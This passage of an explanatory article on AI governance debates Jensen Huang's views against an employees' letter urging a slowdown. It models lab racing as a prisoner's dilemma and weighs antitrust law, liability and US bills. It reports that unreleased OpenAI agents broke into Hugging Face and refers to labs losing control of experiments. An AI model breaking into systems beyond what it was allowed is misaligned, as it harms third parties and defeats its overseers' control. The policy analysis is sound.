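| Shut the laboratories down | They say they can't contain their experiments | "We" |
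| Pay damages, perhaps face prosecution | A company has shipped an unsafe product | Courts |
| Regulate | The harm is actual | Governments |

These statements are consistent with each other, and together they amount to going fast by default and stopping when something is clearly wrong. Huang also said in the CBS interview that the industry should go as fast as it can, irrespective of anyone else, which is harder to reconcile with the rest. Dina calls this the opposite of his earlier advice that companies should pause or pace their work if they feel out of control.

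Huang's advice may have changed less than it seems. Dina's headline dates the earlier advice to August, but the article discusses it alongside his answers at the All-In Summit in mid-September, so the earlier and later advice may be only days apart. In the CBS interview, Huang also said that companies should not go faster than they should. A company that really ignored everyone else would feel free to slow down while its competitors sped up.

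Whether the conditions are consistent with Huang's "0%" depends on what he assumes. He may mean that the world will not end by 2030 because laboratories will stop when they need to. That is consistent, but his forecast then depends on how laboratories behave under pressure. He may instead mean that the world is safe whatever laboratories do, in which case he would need to explain why a laboratory dangerous enough to close could never cause a catastrophe.

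In Dina's account, he told Klein that "we have to shut the labs down" when they cannot contain their experiments. He did not make clear who "we" are. A laboratory can close itself, and a judge can order a company to stop doing something if somebody sues and wins, but no American agency has a general power to close an AI laboratory because its experiments are unsafe. Giving an agency that power would take a new law, which would have to apply before the catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

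The outside auditors Huang supports could at least tell people when a laboratory was in trouble. American law requires publicly traded companies to have their accounts audited, and investors can sell their shares when the auditor finds a problem. An AI auditor would need similar access to a laboratory, and somebody would need to be able to act on the findings. Without a legal requirement, a laboratory could replace an auditor it disliked.

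### Why a laboratory might not slow down alone

Klein put the main objection to Huang by citing the employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It appeared in July with 1,171 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that "intense competitive pressure" discourages any one company or country from holding back alone.

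The letter asks only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. It does not call for an immediate slowdown. Dina counts third-party auditors among the parts of the letter that Huang backed, but the letter does not mention them, although auditing could be one of those tools. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, so the letter was not a revolt by staff against their managers. Altman also said that he had discussed the need to pace AI with White House officials.

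The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is a situation where each side does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two companies, A and B, can each pace their work or race. The table gives invented profits in billions of dollars.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
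| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. A therefore races whatever B does, and B races for the same reasons. Each ends up with 2, when both would have had 3 if they had paced.

Huang rejected the premise, telling Klein that nobody is pushing the laboratories to ship untested products. He is right that competition does not force them to. A and B both have a free choice in the table, and an executive who makes a dangerous choice is responsible for it. But the letter is about the incentive, and being free to slow down does not make it profitable. To answer the letter, Huang would have to show that the numbers in the table are wrong, for example because customers would abandon a company that raced.

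His reply is also about shipping, whereas the letter is about the pace of research. A lab could obey "don't ship" and still race to automate its own research with models it never releases.

Companies meet more than once, which gives them another way out. A could pace as long as B does and race for good once B cheats. Let d be the chance, after each round, that there will be another. Pacing is then worthwhile for A if

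3 / (1 − d) ≥ 4 + 2d / (1 − d), which gives d ≥ 0.5.

The left side is A's expected payoff from pacing throughout. The right side is its expected payoff from cheating once, which is 4 in that round and 2 in each later round. So the agreement can hold if both companies think there is at least a 50% chance of another round, and if each would notice the other cheating. Recursive self-improvement threatens both conditions. A company can work on it in secret, and if the winner's lead became permanent, the loser would have no later round to punish it in.

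The table may also give too pessimistic a picture of what executives want. If they believe that a race could kill everyone, including themselves, racing alone may look worse than pacing together. Swapping the 3s and 4s in the table would make A prefer to pace whenever it thinks B is at least 50% likely to do the same. This is closer to Coxon's account of Anthropic, where people race because they expect nobody else to act responsibly. Such companies would need proof of what their competitors were doing more than they would need punishment. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter partly to create "common knowledge" that companies may need ways to coordinate. He also wants laboratories to start designing them before the government gets involved.

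However, two players are too few to represent the real industry. An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic would not bind Google, Meta or the Chinese laboratories, and each extra company makes cheating harder to detect. The letter therefore calls for an international effort.

### Why companies raised antitrust law

American competition law makes it risky for the laboratories to agree to slow down together. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by competitors to delay their products could look like a plan to limit supply. Executives can go to prison for the worst violations, and injured customers can sue for three times their losses.

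Good intentions are a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 a society of professional engineers told the US Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers competing on price might do dangerously poor work. The court rejected the argument, holding that only Congress could decide that competition itself was too dangerous. A safety standard that leaves companies free to compete has a better chance of surviving in court, but a lawyer could not assure an AI laboratory that a joint pause would be legal.

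Huang told Klein it was new to him that company heads wanted exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules to slow down. Antitrust relief could help companies keep a promise to slow down, but relief from product liability would make racing cheaper, which is hard to defend as a safety measure.

The car industry's history is a reason to share Huang's suspicion even of antitrust relief. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled without admitting it. A pact among AI laboratories could likewise slow safety work or keep out a competitor with a better method.

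Mowshowitz still considers an antitrust waiver the easiest concrete first step, because it would let laboratories talk to each other and test one another. Congress could limit the waiver to those activities and exclude prices, customers and release dates. The letter asks the government to lead, which is legally safer because companies may lawfully lobby for a rule that slows all of them, even where privately agreeing on the same rule would be illegal.

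### Paying for harm or preventing it

Liability, the legal responsibility to pay for harm after it happens, could also get A and B out of the dilemma. If racing added more than $1 billion to each company's expected legal costs, each would earn more by pacing, whatever the other did. Huang told Klein that companies that ship unsafe products already face civil and possibly criminal liability. Cantrill agrees that existing law can hold the laboratories to account, and says Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, has made the case more thoroughly.

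Product liability covers only products that a company has sold or otherwise distributed, which leaves out the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released them. A victim of such an accident can still sue for negligence, but would normally have to prove that the laboratory was careless. Mowshowitz would go further than Huang and make developers strictly liable when an AI system does something that would be a crime if a person did it on purpose. Developers would then have to pay even if they had been careful.

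Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, worked out when liability is better than rules that companies must meet beforehand in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He compared them on four points:

- who knows more about the danger, the company or the regulator
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether it might escape a lawsuit altogether
- how much each system costs to run

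The first point favours liability for AI, because laboratories know far more about their models than officials do. The last point does too, because courts act only when something goes wrong, while a regulator has to check everyone. Huang's preference therefore makes good sense for an ordinary accident, such as an agent deleting a customer's files, where the victim knows who did it and the company can afford to pay.

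Liability works less well for a catastrophe, because the company may be unable to pay for all the damage. Suppose an AI company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing a disaster that costs $100 trillion, and could halve that risk by spending $20 billion. The precaution would save society $500 billion on average (0.5% × $100 trillion). But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so the precaution would save it only $5 billion on average (0.5% × $1 trillion). If it cared only about its legal bill, it wouldn't spend the $20 billion. Stricter liability would not help, because the company still couldn't pay more than it is worth.

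Shavell's third point, that those who cause harm may escape being sued, also applies to AI. Human extinction would leave no one to sue, and if thousands of agents from several companies contributed to a financial crash, victims might never prove whose agents caused it.

In reply, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award extra damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. If the carelessness behind the $100 trillion disaster produces 1,000 such near misses for every disaster, charging $100 billion for each near miss would make the laboratory face the full expected cost. A trillion-dollar company could pay those amounts, and courts would still exist to collect them.

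This ingenious answer suits Huang's position, because the court would be responding to something that had actually happened, but it has two serious difficulties. Nobody knows how many near misses there are for every catastrophe, so judges and juries would have to rely on the kind of estimate that Huang says has no scientific basis. The US Supreme Court also said in a 2003 insurance case that punitive damages of ten or more times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, that would limit punitive damages to about $90 million, less than a thousandth of what the example requires.

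Shavell thought governments could combine rules with liability, and most do. Drivers, for example, need a licence before driving and have to pay for a crash afterwards. Rules before release would be most useful against disasters too large for any company to pay for, and liability could deal with the rest. Mowshowitz's warning about bad rules would still apply, but less to a rule that requires a result, such as passing a containment test, than to one that specifies how to train a model.

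### Washington and California

President Trump has sided with Huang. Trump wrote on his social network in September that the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "is a HOAX", Hong reports, and used the same word when he phoned Huang on stage at the All-In Summit. Stanciuc wrote that Huang agreed with Trump, but Dina notes that Huang did not use the word and said the predictions were not grounded in science.

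At the G20 meeting, the administration hoped other countries would sign the "Carolina Principles", a pact to take a hands-off approach to regulating AI, according to Gizmodo. Altman told the ministers there that adopting AI was "non-negotiable", though he also wanted enough constraints on OpenAI's systems to avoid catastrophic risks. By late October, observers thought American regulators were unlikely to intervene, AFP reported.

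California is already trying the approach Huang prefers. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) reports that the state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The case is at an early stage. Under negligence law, a company generally has to guard only against harm it could reasonably have expected. The warnings Huang calls irresponsible could therefore make liability more effective, because a laboratory whose own staff have publicly predicted a loss of control will struggle to argue in court that it was unforeseeable.

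Members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which had become law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model, making Huang's "don't ship" the government's decision. Neither bill would necessarily slow research inside a laboratory.

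The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, comes closest to what the employees' letter describes. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast models' capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which could cover an accident like the one at Hugging Face. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so even if it passed in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028. The AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers before then.
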